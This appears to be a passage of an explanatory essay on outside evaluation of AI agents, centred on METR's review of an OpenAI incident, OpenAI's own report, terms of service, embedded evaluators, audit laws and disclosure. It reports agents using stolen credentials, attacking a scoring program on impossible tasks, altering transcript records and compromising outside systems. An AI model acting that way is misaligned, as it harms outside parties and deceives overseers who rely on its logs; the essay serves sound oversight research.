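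The three researchers' heavy reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol is a more serious weakness in the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had agents read them and produce over a thousand pages of analysis. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. In one case, it described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the action was malicious and deceptive. In another, it overlooked a large amount of data, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. They checked what they could by hand, but say that other errors probably remain and that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception by the model.

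The headline counts are probably more reliable than the descriptions of motive. It takes little judgement to count the agents that posted on a message board, but explaining why they posted requires interpreting long, obscure passages of reasoning.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and the researchers paraphrased other passages. They state that no hidden redaction removed anything important to their conclusions.

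### How OpenAI's account compares

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen it beforehand, and checking it was outside their assignment. OpenAI had seen their findings, though, so agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than if neither team had known the other's results.

Both reports attribute most of the activity to the research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, and treat impossible tasks as an important cause. OpenAI found that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

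The company's account covers a longer period, from May, when agents in training first left messages for each other, through a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. It also describes missed warnings. On 27 June, for example, staff linked suspicious network activity to the same cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it. An outsider would need the original alerts, internal messages and interviews to judge that decision, which METR was not assigned to do.

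The two accounts emphasize different motives. OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to understand the scoring program. OpenAI's shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), narrows this difference by also describing agents that already had the right answer and kept attacking because of their beliefs about the scoring.

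The accounts of falsified records are harder to reconcile. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered commands and outputs in transcripts that OpenAI gave them and that they believed were the real records. OpenAI may keep a separate log that the agents couldn't alter, or it may mean something narrower by "affected". The published reports don't settle this.

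OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, using the Codex harness and its system prompt could cut the rate at which a model compromised outside systems to less than 1% of the rate with a simpler prompt. METR didn't test this claim, which Codex customers have the most reason to care about. Elsewhere in the same report, OpenAI attributes a similar drop to the ChatGPT harness. An outside tester could try part of the Codex experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex's public code, though the safeguards on an ordinary account might block the tasks. Only OpenAI could repeat it with the research model.

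### What the terms of service allow

Testers without a special agreement must accept the same terms as other customers. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use prohibited reverse engineering, automatically extracting output, and using output to develop competing models. Anthropic's consumer terms had similar rules on reverse engineering and competing products. They also prohibited automated access unless the customer used an API key or had Anthropic's permission. Both companies made an exception where the law protects reverse engineering. Vendors revise these terms, so a tester should save the version in force on the day of the test.

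Several methods described earlier could conflict with rules like these. Reading a program's compressed code is close to reverse engineering, and running hundreds of scripted tasks on a personal subscription could count as automated access. A company that sells its own agent, such as Explyt, might also worry that publishing a comparison with Claude Code would break the rule on competing products. How a court would treat any of these cases is uncertain. Using an API key avoids at least the rule on automated access.

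*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that such terms, and the way companies enforce them, discourage good-faith safety research. It proposes that developers promise not to take legal action against researchers for this work or suspend their accounts. Both promises are necessary because a company can end a study by closing an account, without taking legal action.

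Vendors are right to be cautious, since an attacker can claim to be a researcher. A safe harbour can deal with this by protecting only people who follow published rules, such as testing on their own data and reporting what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) develops the idea, proposing standard reports for flaws in AI systems, rules of conduct for testers, and a shared way to pass reports to every company affected. But a safe harbour only protects what testers can already do from outside, and gives them no right to see hidden reasoning or server logs.

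### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Later that month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, which includes a pledge to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

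By mid-October, Anthropic had given a six-person METR team access like an employee's. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," though he would still rather have the team there than not. METR's work at OpenAI supports his concern, because three people examining one week's incident had to leave most of the reading to a model.

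OpenAI announced four narrower assessments on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but also plans to publish findings.

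Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read Slack, where employees discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. METR had asked for access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI replies that no standards exist for such assessments yet, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

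These assessments cover models in training and internal use, not Codex as customers run it. They could reveal something about Codex's models, but not whether a new version of the harness asks for approval when it should. Anthropic's evaluators can examine how the company deploys its models, which could include Claude Code, but a general promise of access doesn't commit anyone to test that product.

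### Secrets and the right to publish

Companies restrict evaluators mainly to protect trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports fears that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The fear is reasonable, since training data and methods are valuable, but the same information can be necessary to explain a risk, as someone with knowledge of past negotiations told Reuters.

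Reuters' sources said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic said this was not true of all its discussions. It said evaluators it already worked with could decide what to publish, but it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports. This would be an improvement on METR's June evaluation, which needed OpenAI's approval.

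Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is a compromise. The online commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes its terms, under which OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours out of the reports, but it also lets OpenAI block a true finding that rests on one person's account. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers would at least learn that something was missing.

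Employees must also feel free to talk to assessors. OpenAI dismissed three employees while it was still finalising its contracts with assessors. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Whichever account is right, the dismissals could make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

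### Audit laws and the courts

State laws could make some outside checks compulsory. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, which cover the developer of a powerful model, not each product built on it. California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. The registry could help customers find out who an auditor is, but the bill doesn't by itself require anyone to test a coding agent.

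A yearly audit can check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but it isn't suited to tracking an agent's behaviour, because some harnesses get new versions several times a week. An auditor could instead check how the company tests each release and whether it acts on the results.

Courts can sometimes obtain records that a voluntary assessor can't. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that its attorney general alleged the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over documents, although the public may never see them.

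### Disclosure and conflicts of interest

A tester who finds a security hole should normally tell the vendor privately, give it time to fix the problem, and then publish. This practice, called responsible disclosure, protects users from attackers who would otherwise learn about the hole first. OpenAI followed it when its agents found a flaw in another company's software, reporting the flaw to the developer on 6 July.

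When a tester finds a false claim in an agent's documentation, a long delay before publishing protects the vendor's reputation while customers continue to rely on the claim. The tester should still ask the vendor for a reply first, because the test may be wrong. If the vendor confirms the finding, as HAL's maintainers did for Liu, it becomes more credible. A week or two is probably enough for a reply about documentation, whereas a security fix may take months.

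The tester should also disclose who paid for the work and any other business it has with the vendor. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. This seems right, because a critical report could cost Accenture far more than the evaluation fee.

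Testers can have conflicts of interest even when they refuse payment. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's model and needs companies to invite it back. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from allowing future investigations affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.
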